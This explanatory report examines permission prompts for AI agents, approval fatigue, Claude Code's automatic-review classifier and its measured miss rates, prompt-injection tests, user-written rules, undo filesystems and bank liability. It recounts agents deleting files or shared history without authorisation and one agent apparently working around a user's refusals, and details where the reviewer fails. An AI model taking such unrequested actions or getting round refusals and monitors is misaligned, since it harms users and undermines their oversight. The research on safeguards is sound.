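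Many users had found ways to see fewer prompts. In mid-2026, 25% of interactive sessions began in bypass mode, in which the agent acts without asking for permission. Of all users, 62% had either used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, the typed instructions that a computer runs directly. Gusto, which sells payroll software, adopted automatic review because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks entirely. Skimming prompts is safer than turning them off, because a user who skims may still catch an obvious mistake.

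People also gave the agent more freedom as they gained experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. The increase may partly reflect who kept using the tool, since the heaviest users might have been bolder from the start. The data covered people who had signed up since 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the following February was averaging about five a day.

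Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn runs from the user's message until the agent stops working. Anthropic suggests that these users had switched from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. The most common reason for interrupting was to give the agent missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Watching the work is a reasonable way to correct an agent's course, but it is less useful against sudden damage. A command that deletes a folder may finish before anyone can react, and Summer Yue couldn't stop OpenClaw from her phone even though she saw it deleting her email.

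### Why careful developers approve without reading

Developers who review code carefully often approve an agent's actions without close review. In Wu and colleagues' survey of 203 developers, 61% of careful code reviewers often did this for at least one type of action, compared with 67% of other developers, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers were somewhat selective, since 36% often approved internet access or connected tools without close review, compared with 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files. Those who inspected line-by-line changes to their code were more careful about some of the riskiest actions, perhaps because they had something concrete to check.

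Knowing about the danger didn't seem to make people more careful. Among developers who knew of at least one security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. People who use agents more may both hear of more problems and approve more requests, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long each person had used agents. Only 46 people knew of no problems, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Still, the result suggests that publicising the probability of harm, *p*, is unlikely to make people read their prompts. Developers of systems whose failure could injure people or disrupt operations also reported approving six of the seven types of action less carefully than other developers did.

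The answers are self-reported, and approving a familiar, low-risk action without close review can be sensible, so Wu and colleagues treat approving without close review as a habit and not necessarily a mistake.

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Just under half said they read permission requests carefully, about a third said they skimmed them, and 21% said they approved them by default. Most said they paid more attention to requests that would let the agent write, delete or gain extra privileges (77%), or that they hadn't expected (64%).

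The interviewees' reasons for paying less attention were mostly practical. One said there were too many requests and had stopped caring after seeing many similar ones. Another was often in a rush to deliver something. Some relied on a sandbox to contain any damage, which is a good reason to read less if the sandbox does limit what the agent can reach. One person complained that an agent is no faster if "every 10 seconds I have to click something". In the survey, 34% admitted becoming less careful over time, and the true share may be higher because people don't always notice such a change.

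Salerno and colleagues warn that people may repeatedly approve requests because they are tired or facing a deadline, rather than because they want to allow them. An agent that learned from past approvals when to stop asking could therefore grant itself permissions its owner never meant to give.

### How automatic review works

Suppose a programmer tells Claude Code to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel versions of a project's code, some on the programmer's computer and some on a server shared with colleagues. The agent lists the branches on the server and prepares to delete a batch of them. As Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes, the system handles this in stages:

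1. It allows actions that can't change anything, such as reading and searching files, without any review. The agent can therefore look through the project freely. Actions that the user has already allowed through a narrow rule also go ahead.
2. It allows edits to files inside the project folder, because the programmer can review them later in the project's version history.
3. It sends everything else to a fast filter. The deletion is a shell command, so it goes there. A model answers only yes or no to whether the action should be blocked, with an instruction to block if in doubt.
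4. If the filter flags the action, the model examines the same information again and reasons about it before deciding. Here it blocks the deletion, because the request was vague, the loss would be permanent, and the programmer may have meant only the branches on their own computer.
5. The agent receives the reason for the block and an instruction to find a safer approach, without trying to get around the restriction. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it has to ask the user. If it is running where nobody can answer, the session ends.

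The fifth step lets the agent keep working after a mistaken block without the user's help. It also lets the agent try to reach the forbidden result another way. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests from a different agent, which then stopped asking and carried on. The interviewee felt that it had worked around the refusals.

The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the material it has read, such as web pages and files. The explanations therefore can't persuade the reviewer to approve an action, and instructions hidden in the material can't reach it directly. But the reviewer sometimes lacks information it needs. If the agent cancels a job with a particular number, for example, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent found that number in a list or generated it without a source. Anthropic tested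 a version that included the omitted text, but it did worse at catching unauthorised actions.

Another check scans incoming material for hidden instructions and warns the agent if it finds any. By August the company had also given the reviewer more facts about the project, such as whether code was going to a public or private destination.

### The error rates published in March

The slower check prevents most of the fast filter's mistaken blocks. In a test on 10,000 actions from the company's own staff, the filter alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and adding the slower check cut that to 0.4%. In a task with 500 harmless actions, that means two mistaken blocks instead of about 42, which matters to anyone deciding whether to leave automatic review on.

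The slower check also increased the share of dangerous actions that got through. Anthropic collected 52 real cases in which Claude Code had gone beyond what an employee had authorised. The filter alone missed 6.6% of them, and the complete system missed 17%. With only 52 cases, the complete system's true miss rate for similar actions could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The collection contained only cases that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards, so it may have left out the subtlest ones.

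In most of the misses the company examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might ask the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the agent might overwrite the shared history to do so. The request is related to the action but doesn't authorise it. Changing the reviewer's instructions to fix this did more harm than good.

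In March, Anthropic said that automatic review was a substantial improvement for people who had been using bypass mode, but arguably worse for anyone who carefully checked every action. In August, it became clearer how many people were that careful.

### The test with 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm. The testers knew they were in a coding study but not which behavior the researchers were measuring, and they worked on a project set up for the study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it caused no harm. The researchers then compared the testers' decisions with the results of automatic review on the same commands.

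The testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and automatic review blocked 89%. The published counts also show how often the two agreed.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic review blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Automatic review allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Using both checks would have stopped only six more commands than automatic review alone. A company that kept a prompt for every action would have gained very little extra protection from these testers, while interrupting them constantly.

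Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The reviewer's performance didn't change with the length of the session. The drop in refusals is the most direct evidence of approval fatigue in Claude Code, though the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Fatigue can't be the only problem, because most testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session.

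These results call for caution because Anthropic commissioned the study and published it to support a change it wanted to make. The testers were also working on code that wasn't theirs, so their private share of the loss from a mistake (*s* in the choice rule) was close to zero. A programmer whose own files are at risk may read more closely. But even if people were four times as attentive at work as the testers were, they would catch about 54% of such commands, well short of 89%.

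Each tester also saw only one planted command, which was clearly dangerous. Real overreach is often harder to recognise, because the action resembles something the user asked for. People who miss an obvious danger will probably miss a subtle one, but the reviewer is also likely to do worse on subtle cases. A reviewer can also catch more dangerous commands by blocking more commands overall. The study doesn't report the rate of mistaken blocks for the same sessions, so the 0.4% from March is the closest available figure.

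In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the developer Willison (2026) accepted that automatic review is better than constant prompts, but pointed out that it would still have missed 11% of the commands.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared the two methods in real use. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Among these flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automatic review contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a company's live database.

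These percentages don't show how common harm was across all sessions, because they depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose each method had 10,000 sessions, 20 of them harmful, and the systems flagged all 20. If they flagged 317 sessions in total with manual approval and 833 with automatic review, the harmful shares of flagged sessions would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the methods were equally safe. The published percentages alone can't rule out this possibility.

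The users had also chosen their own method. Someone who works on a company's live systems may keep manual approval because the stakes are high, which also makes their mistakes more serious. Randomly assigning users to a method and counting harm in every session would avoid both problems.

### How it did against attacks

Anthropic also paid Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to test the system by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. After Anthropic used some of these attacks to improve the reviewer, the share it missed fell from 12% to 7%. The reviewer also missed fewer of the attacks that Anthropic hadn't seen, which suggests that it hadn't merely learned to recognise particular examples.

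Another firm, Trajectory Labs, tested 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models with automatic review. However, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09% in bypass mode, which has no reviewer. Because the models resisted nearly all the attacks on their own, the test provides little evidence that the reviewer is effective.

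The same test is more informative about the reviewer in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time when the OpenAI model had full access and 5.83% of the time with Codex's reviewer, a reduction of about 70%. The test is less reliable for comparing the safety of the two companies' agents, because Anthropic commissioned it, it left out the protections in each company's own browser tools, and OpenAI had released a newer reviewer by the time the results appeared.

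Willison wanted more independent confirmation before believing that Anthropic had solved prompt injection. He was particularly worried about malicious software packages that an agent might install during routine work. He planned instead to look for ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

### What independent tests found

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), published in April, was the first independent evaluation of Claude Code's automatic review. It used 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, in which the user's goal was clear but the permitted scope or the level of risk wasn't. Automatic review missed 81.0% of the actions that went too far.

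Part of the reason was that 36.8% of the actions that changed something were edits inside the project folder, which the system allows without review. But the reviewer also did badly on the 160 actions it examined. It blocked 29.7% of the unauthorised ones and 31.9% of the authorised ones, so it did no better than chance at telling them apart.

| Who ran the test, and when they published it | Dangerous actions | Missed |
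|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March | 52 real cases of overreach | 17% |
| Anthropic, March | 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Anthropic, August | 1,053 clearly dangerous commands | 11% |
| Apollo Research for Anthropic, August | Synthetic attacks, after improvements | 7% |
| Ji and colleagues, April | Overreach on deliberately ambiguous requests | 81.0% |

The results are compatible because the tests contained different kinds of action, and Ji and colleagues also attribute the gap between 17% and 81.0% to the workload. The reviewer does well when the command is plainly dangerous and badly when the danger depends on what the user meant. How well it works for a real user will therefore depend on how often they give vague instructions. The April test predates the summer's improvements, so the current reviewer may do better.

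In October, *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 682 tasks that could lead to harm, such as leaking a password or deleting data. Harm occurred in 14.8% of tasks with Claude Code's automatic review and 19.7% with no approval step. In 102 further tasks, a harmless-looking command ran a tool containing damaging code, which is close to Willison's worry about malicious packages. Harm occurred in 62.7% of these tasks with automatic review and 71.6% with no approval step, a difference small enough to be chance.

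Automatic review also reduced the share of the 682 tasks that the agent completed safely, from 57.4% without any approval to 44.0%, partly because the agent declined or stopped to ask more often.

These results are better evidence about the design than about the product people use, because the researchers used other companies' models as both agent and reviewer. The agent without approval also ran in different software, which may account for some of the differences. The researchers made a fairer comparison within Claude Code by replacing the reviewer with their own system, which runs each command in an isolated copy of the project and judges what it did. Harm then fell to 10.0% and 6.9%. This suggests that a reviewer needs to see a command's effects, since its text may look normal.

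### Whether people will use up the extra safety

When something becomes safer, people may use it more or take greater risks with it, which is called a rebound. A Claude Code user who no longer has to answer permission prompts may leave the agent running overnight or run several at once, so the agents have more opportunities to attempt something dangerous.

The testers' results allow a rough estimate of how large the rebound would have to be to cancel the benefit of automatic review. If an agent attempts 1,000 dangerous commands, people miss 864 and automatic review misses 110. For automatic review to miss 864, the agent's exposure, meaning the number of dangerous commands it attempts, would have to grow nearly eightfold, to about 7,850. The figure would be different for people who were more or less careful than the testers to begin with.

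| User's previous method | Missed before | Missed with automatic review | Growth in exposure that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts, as the testers used them | 86.4% | 11% | Nearly 8 times |
| Bypass mode | 100% | 11% | About 9 times |
| Prompts, if the reviewer misses 17% | 86.4% | 17% | About 5 times |
| Prompts, if the user catches half and the reviewer misses 17% | 50% | 17% | About 3 times |
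| Prompts, if the user catches 90% | 10% | 11% | None, because the risk rises immediately |

The last three rows combine figures from different tests or assume a level of attention, so they are only illustrations. The margin could be much smaller on ambiguous requests. If people missed 86.4% of those too and automatic review missed 81%, a 7% increase in exposure would be enough to erase it. Nobody has measured how well people do on the same requests.

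The number of hours that one person's agents run can grow eightfold. One agent supervised for an eight-hour day runs for eight hours, while three agents left on day and night run for a total of 72, nine times as long. Nuro, a self-driving technology company, already uses automatic review for research agents that work overnight. The average user's total has probably grown much less. Anthropic reports that business customers who use automatic review submit about 25% more batches of code for approval than those who don't. That figure doesn't measure danger, and more productive programmers may have adopted automatic review sooner.

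Agents had begun running unattended for longer even before automatic review arrived. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, then fell somewhat. The typical turn stayed at about 45 seconds. So the growth was confined to a small number of ambitious users, who are also the most likely to produce a large rebound.

Longer runs may increase the size of a loss, *L*, as well as the number of dangerous attempts. An agent that makes a mistake at midnight can build on it until morning, whereas a programmer at the desk might have noticed it within minutes. But a rebound also has benefits. If exposure grew eightfold because people got eight times as much work done, the total harm would be about the same as before and the harm per task would be much lower. The extra work would mostly benefit the user, however, and some of the harm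 could fall on colleagues or customers.

### Making automatic review the default

Anthropic introduced automatic review on 24 March 2026 as a trial for small business teams and opened it to all Claude Code users on 10 July, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). At launch, Anthropic still advised people to use it in an isolated environment and warned that it might slightly increase cost and delay. Users had to turn it on themselves.

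Automatic review became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August. A week earlier, Anthropic had stopped charging subscribers on those plans for the reviewer's computing. New users now get this protection without having to find a setting, pay for the review or answer a prompt, so their effort cost, *c*, is lower than with the prompts it replaced. Microsoft's passwordless default for new accounts works in the same way. Anthropic has a commercial reason to pay for the reviewer, because customers can give an uninterrupted agent more work.

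Automatic review has since become the starting mode on every plan, as of version 2.1.283, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic's current documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, confirms this for sessions in a terminal or in the code editor VS Code. If a downloaded project's own settings file is set to start Claude Code in bypass mode, the session starts with prompts instead.

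On 22 October Anthropic announced that automatic review would become the default in most of its other Claude apps the following week, for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. The evidence for this wider change is weaker, because the published tests cover only Claude Code. Programmers can usually restore an earlier version of a file, but users can't take back a wrong email that their agent has sent. The company still recommends that people check the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

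Other companies offer similar reviewers, including Meta's Sentinel, which checks what Muse does. Codex's reviewer covers fewer actions than Claude Code's. *Shall We Approve?* notes that Codex normally works in a sandbox and sends an action for review only if the action needs to reach outside the workspace. The reviewer therefore has fewer chances to make a mistake, but the agent can still damage files inside the workspace without review.

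A default doesn't apply to users who have already chosen a different setting. Anthropic said that users who had set their own default might get a one-time invitation to switch, and that pinned defaults would not change. Users who chose bypass mode have the most to gain from automatic review, but it won't save them any prompts, because they already see none, and it will occasionally block something they wanted done.

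## Rules users write in advance, and actions that can be undone

Permission prompts and automatic review both check each action as it comes up. A user could instead set rules before the agent starts, or let it act and then undo any mistakes. Either approach might spare people most of the prompts, but few products offer them. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents, and found that the commercial ones tended to offer an AI reviewer as the only alternative to constant requests.

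### One simulated day under three arrangements

Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested whether people protect themselves better with rules of their own. In August 2026, 113 US residents who didn't work in software supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions. It sorted their inbox, got them to the airport and finished their travel plans. Eleven actions belonged to the tasks they had been given, such as booking a $35 ride. The other seven went beyond those tasks:

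- calling the airport to confirm the flight;
- adding $12 of travel insurance;
- permanently deleting an old work timesheet;
- reading recent bank transactions;
- posting publicly that the user was travelling;
- buying a $25 lounge pass;
- reading private messages.

One group of 34 people approved or denied every action. For a second group of 44, a model had judged each action beforehand. It let eight run and referred ten to the person, including all seven that went too far. The remaining 35 people wrote rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five routine actions, such as searching the inbox, fell outside those categories and ran automatically.

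| Average per person | Approving each action | Automatic review | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Permission prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

User-written rules gave the weakest protection. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approving each action and 14.5 points less than automatic review. Only the first gap remained statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Most requested actions went ahead in all three groups.

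Yan recruited some of the rule-writers later, without random assignment. That doesn't explain the result, because the gaps were wider, at 25.0 and 19.0 points, among the 94 people from the original random assignment.

The rules cut the number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but they didn't reliably save time, because people first had to write them. Compared with approving each action, they saved 13 seconds after adjustment, but the true effect could plausibly range from 46 seconds saved to 21 seconds lost.

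### Why the rules stopped so little

People rarely used the rules to decide in advance what the agent could do. Of the 140 rules they wrote, 114 were "ask", which postpones the decision until the agent requests permission. Another 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow".

The 35 people who wrote rules faced 245 overreaching actions in total. Their "never" rules blocked 31, and their "allow" rules let 15 through. The other 199 triggered prompts, and people approved 133 of them. Overall, 148 overreaching actions ran, most of them because a person approved them when prompted.

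This explains why the rules were little better than prompts, but not why they did worse. Rule-writers approved 67% of the overreaching requests they saw, compared with 40% for people asked to approve each action and 46% for those with automatic review. The most cautious rule-writers had chosen "never" and so saw fewer of these requests, which would raise the approval rate for the requests that were shown. But even counting the actions that were blocked automatically, 60% of the overreaching actions ran. Yan couldn't establish the cause. Perhaps people who have set rules feel they have already dealt with the risk. The rule-writers rated their control as highly as the other groups did, although they had less protection.

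Some also went back on answers they had given about similar actions before the day began. In 56 cases, a rule-writer saw a prompt for something they had said the assistant should never do, and in 24 of those they approved it.

The four categories were probably too broad for firm answers. A "never" rule on spending would have stopped the lounge pass, but also the ride to the airport. Preferences about private information are even finer, so a single rule can't express them. In *It's My Agent, Not Me*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) showed 169 people nine versions of a message in each of several situations, varying how much detail it gave and how clearly it identified someone. One participant accepted an agent's general account of their recent trauma but rejected more detailed versions. People were also less willing to disclose identifying details when an AI agent was sending the message.

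Breadth is only part of the explanation. In Yan's study, both actions that accessed private information went beyond the task, so the user would have lost nothing by choosing "never". Only 10 of the 35 chose it, while 23 chose "ask". They didn't know what would come up that day, so keeping the choice open may have seemed sensible.

A real product would also have to work out which rule applies to each tool. Yan built a classifier for this but did not use it in the experiment. In a separate simulation, the classifier let through 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have blocked.

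The comparison with automatic review also needs care, because Claude Code's reviewer blocks actions, whereas Yan's only referred them to a person. People therefore made every decision about overreach in that group. If the model had blocked the ten actions it referred, it would have stopped all the overreach, but also three of the 11 requested actions.

An action counts as "overreach" here if nobody had asked for it, whether or not it did harm. At least 84% of people in every group approved the call to the airport when asked, and some may have been glad of it. The approvals of reading private messages are more worrying, because none of the day's tasks required it.

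### Why approving each action did comparatively well

In Yan's study, people who were asked to approve every action refused about 60% of the overreach, while 1,053 professional testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands in Claude Code. The conditions in Yan's study were much easier. The session took about 11 minutes, so participants had little time to tire of prompts. The tasks were everyday ones, and each prompt described the consequence in plain words, such as "Read your private messages", whereas a programmer often has to work out the consequence from a technical command.

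The mix of requests probably also helped, because seven of the 18 actions went too far and attentive participants soon learned that they had to refuse some. In ordinary use, a person may see hundreds of harmless requests between two bad ones. The instructions also told participants that their job was to make decisions, like someone supervising a new assistant, and they lost nothing by refusing an action.

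A longer study would have to test whether refusals fall over weeks of use, and whether they fall faster for people who see every action than for people with rules. Overreach would need to be rare, and participants would need to use their own accounts and money. The study would also have to track whether people replace "ask" with firmer answers after the same prompt has interrupted them 20 times, and whether they update a rule when their circumstances change. Comparing broad rules with narrower ones, such as a spending limit or a list of approved recipients, would show how much of the problem came from the four categories.

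Yan's figures imply that writing the rules took about half a minute and answering the remaining prompts took about 98 seconds. If later days went the same way, the rules would save roughly 45 seconds a day compared with approving everything, but the user would also let through about 1.4 more unrequested actions, based on the single day's results.

### Predicting what a user would allow

If people keep choosing "ask", an agent could learn from their answers and ask less often. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried this only for decisions about whether an agent may share a piece of personal data with a tool. They asked 205 US adults to imagine training a personal assistant. For each item, such as a passport number for a travel booking, participants could choose to always share it, share it this once, refuse this once or never share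 it.

The researchers then built a program to predict these decisions. It gave a language model each person's age group, education, gender, attitudes to AI and privacy, and earlier answers. It also found people who had answered similarly and gave the model their choices as a guide, much as an online shop recommends products.

| How much the program knew or attempted | Share of requests it decided | Correct |
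|---|---|---|
| No earlier answers from the person | All | 66.9% |
| Answers about 1–4 tasks | All | 77.7% |
| All available answers | All | 85.1% |
| All available answers, confident predictions only | 25.9% | 94.4% |

These figures are less impressive given that people had agreed to share the data in 69% of the decisions. A program that always shared the data would have been right 69% of the time but useless as protection. How the system handled refusals is a better measure. It would have shared 15.2% of the data that people wanted to withhold, and withheld 14.8% of the data they were willing to share.

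It did worst on some of the most sensitive items. It was right every time about fitness goals but only 59.1% of the time about payment details. With payment details it was mostly too cautious, which would interrupt the user or leave a task unfinished. It also made the opposite error with employment details, sharing 28.6% of those that people had refused to share.

The test covered only firm answers, "always" and "never". Fewer than half of participants' answers about data the task needed were firm. In the rest, participants wanted the assistant to ask again next time, as most of Yan's rule-writers did. The program was therefore tested on the people and questions with the clearest preferences, so its accuracy is weak evidence of how well it would do when someone hasn't made up their mind.

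Copying a user's choices also copies their mistakes. Nearly all participants (97%) at least once shared something the task didn't require. When they wrongly believed an item was necessary, they agreed to share it about 78% of the time. Some past approvals will also reflect fatigue, as with permission prompts. Some people also want to keep making the decision themselves. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 22.4% of developers refused to give blanket permission and preferred to be asked each time.

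Yan suggests a compromise in which the agent detects a pattern and proposes a narrow rule for the user to confirm. After the user approves several messages to the same colleague, for example, the agent could offer to send future ones without approval, while still requiring it for messages to strangers. The user makes one decision instead of dozens and can see what they are agreeing to. Nobody has yet tested whether people would read the proposed rule more carefully than they read individual approval prompts.

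### How agents damage files

Rules and predictions both have to identify a bad action before it happens. If the user can undo the action afterwards, a wrong guess does less harm. In the choice rule, being able to undo an action reduces the loss, *L*, even when the probability of a mistake stays the same. Developers have said they want agents whose actions they can reverse, which would let them recover files that an agent has damaged.

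Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. Of these, 158 described actual harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 pointed out a weakness. In one case, an agent tried to delete a file named "~" and erased the user's home folder instead, because that symbol also stands for the home folder.

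Users had approved actions automatically in 80 of the reports (28%). In 31 (11%), a prompt had appeared but didn't show what the command would do to the user's files. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine whatever the script contains. Some reports involved both problems.

People also removed protections that got in their way. One user turned off delete protection so that an agent could clear out duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Some users switched off sandboxes that blocked legitimate work, because the agent kept asking to run commands outside them.

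Where the outcome was known, 40% of the damage was permanent, 31% was easy to repair and 29% took considerable effort to repair. People are more likely to post about a wiped drive than about a file they restored in a minute, so these percentages don't show how often agents cause damage.

### A filesystem with undo

Zhong and colleagues argue that the filesystem, the part of a computer that stores and retrieves files, should provide the protection. It handles every change to a file, whichever command made it. They built one called YoloFS, after "YOLO mode", a nickname for bypass mode. Suppose an agent builds a program that includes a malicious component:

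1. The agent runs the build command without a permission prompt. YoloFS holds every change in a separate area, leaving the user's real files as they were.
2. The malicious component tries to read the user's SSH key, a credential for entering other computers. YoloFS pauses it and asks the user about that particular file. The user refuses, and can make the refusal a lasting rule for that file.
3. When the command finishes, YoloFS saves a snapshot and gives the agent a list of the files that changed and any access it blocked.
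4. The agent notices that something is wrong, returns to the previous snapshot and tries a different component.
5. At the end of the session, the user reviews the remaining changes and either applies them to the real files or discards them. The agent can't do this itself.

The user can therefore answer a question about a file instead of deciphering a command, and the answer still applies if the agent tries a different command. The user does most of the checking at the end, when there is one set of results to judge.

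The researchers tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command secretly did damage. One command was supposed to format code but also deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code allowed the damage in ten tasks and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, it detected and reversed the damage in eight. In the remaining three, it accepted the changes as normal, including the deletion of a source code folder, but the real files were still intact and the user could have rejected the changes.

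On 112 routine tasks, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it. With YoloFS, it averaged 0.4 interruptions per task, down from 0.9. OpenAI's Codex, which used a sandbox, also averaged 0.4. YoloFS barely slowed the computer. In a realistic programming job, applying more than 100,000 changed files at the end took an extra 3.5 seconds.

A program answered the prompts in these tests instead of people, and the count of interruptions includes permission requests but not the final review. Someone who approves commands unread may also apply the final changes unread, and the damage that Claude Code accepted in three of the tasks would then become real. The projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so the damage was easy to spot in the list of changes, but a long session could change thousands of files. Even so, an inattentive user is better off than in bypass mode, because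 the agent has already had a chance to catch its own mistakes.

YoloFS currently works only on Linux, and few people who run agents in bypass mode to save time will install it themselves. They would benefit more if the makers of agents or operating systems built it in.

### What undo cannot reach

A filesystem can restore only what it stores. *Revisable by Design* separates actions that have an exact reverse from those that someone can only make up for, such as sending a correction after a mistaken email (*Revisable by Design*, 2026), and those with no remedy. Applied to the errands people give personal agents, the differences look like this:

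| What the agent did | Possible remedy | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Archived the wrong messages | Move them back | Nothing |
| Overwrote a shared document | Restore the old version | Colleagues' later edits may disappear |
| Booked the wrong ticket | Cancel it | A cancellation fee |
| Sent a mistaken email | Send a correction | The recipient has read the first one |
| Paid the wrong company | Ask for the money back | The company may refuse |
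| Disclosed a password | Change the password | Whatever a stranger took in the meantime |
| Disclosed a medical record | None | A stranger knows its contents |

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, tried to measure how common irreversible actions are by classifying 536 tools that agents can use. Of the 203 tools that change something, they classed 115 (57%) as irreversible. These labels are drafts, and the true share could be higher. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the ratings, mostly by approving an AI system's suggestions, he or she left about half unchanged and rated nearly all the others as harder to reverse.

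In a test with shared documents, restoring a complete earlier copy erased whatever another person had written since. Merging the versions kept the other person's work if the two edits were in separate paragraphs, but someone had to decide how to resolve overlapping edits. An undo button that doesn't account for other people's edits can do new damage while appearing to work. *Task-State Governance* (2026) recommends marking the steps that can't be reversed, so that users don't assume they can undo everything.

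Asking only about actions that are hard to undo would not have reduced the number of prompts in a test by Waghmare and Sufi. They applied such a rule to records of 1,209 harmless agent sessions. It would have produced 1,904 prompts, slightly more than the 1,895 from asking before every action that changes something. Nearly everything those agents changed counted as hard to reverse under the rule.

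Developers can make more actions reversible, but few have. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents that keep running between tasks, found that only 27 of 435 works included any way to return to an earlier state. A delay can sometimes substitute for undo. Yan proposes a short countdown before some actions, during which the user can cancel, but this doesn't help a user who is asleep.

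Undo therefore suits coding agents, which mostly change files, better than personal agents. Of the 18 actions in Yan's simulated day, ten sent something, spent money or read private information. If undo covered the other eight, the user would still see ten prompts, as many as with automatic review. Of the seven actions that went too far, undo would cover only the deleted timesheet.

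## Making banks, manufacturers and agent vendors pay for insecurity

A bank can refund a payment that software can't undo. In the early 1990s, countries had different rules on when banks had to do this. Ross Anderson compared how banks behaved when they bore the cost of fraud and when their customers did.

### Disputed cash withdrawals

When a customer disputes a cash withdrawal, the bank may insist that only the right card and PIN could have produced it, and the customer can't inspect the bank's computers to check. Anderson describes a US court case over such a dispute in *Liability and Computer Security* (1994). Dorothy Judd denied making several withdrawals that Citibank had charged to her account. The judge ruled that Citibank couldn't simply claim its systems were infallible, because that left her with an "unmeetable burden of proof". US banks then had to refund disputed electronic withdrawals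 unless they could prove that the customer was attempting fraud.

When customers complained, British banks told them that they were lying or mistaken, or that a friend or relative had robbed them. One policeman came home from holiday and reported six withdrawals, totalling £460, that he didn't recall making. His bank had him prosecuted for attempted deception. The trial revealed that the bank had 150–200 other disputed transactions and had investigated none of them. The court convicted him, but he won his appeal in 1996.

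False claims cost the average US bank only about $15,000 a year, although British bankers predicted a huge number of them if they paid everyone who complained. Where the risk was higher, as in New York and Los Angeles, US banks put cameras at cash machines to settle disputes.

Turning complaints away also kept British banks from learning about fraud. Anderson points out in *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (1993) that without central records of complaints, the banks couldn't spot patterns, and dishonest staff knew they were unlikely to be caught. In 1992 a Treasury minister said that errors affected at most two of the 3 million daily withdrawals, or 1 in 1.5 million. While hundreds of customers were suing, the banks' estimate rose to 1 in 34,000. Anderson guessed that the rate was 1 in 10,000.

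US banks bore more of the losses but spent less on security. Most of them protected PINs with ordinary software, while British banks bought special hardware. Anderson concluded that the hardware's real purpose was to help British banks win arguments with customers. US banks would have gained only protection from it, and most saw little point in buying it. Anderson later wrote that US banks had spent their money more effectively and suffered much less fraud, while banks in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands grew careless. In *Security Economics*, he credits Hal Varian with explaining this as moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss.

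The comparison is better evidence of how liability affects banks than of how much fraud it prevents. The countries differed in other ways, and Anderson was an expert adviser to the customers suing the British banks.

### What Regulation E asks of customers

Regulation E, the US rule on electronic payments from bank accounts, limits what customers can lose when someone steals their card. *Back to Basics*, from America's Credit Unions, sets out the limits, which depend on when the unauthorised payments happen.

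| When the payments happen | Most the customer can lose |
|---|---|
| Up to two business days after the customer learns of the theft | $50 |
| Later, but within 60 days of the statement showing the first one | $500 |
| More than 60 days after that statement | No limit |

Carelessness doesn't raise these limits. The CFPB, the US regulator for consumer finance, gives the example of a customer who writes the PIN on the card. Customers mainly have to read their statements and report a theft quickly, which is much easier for them than finding a fault in the bank's software.

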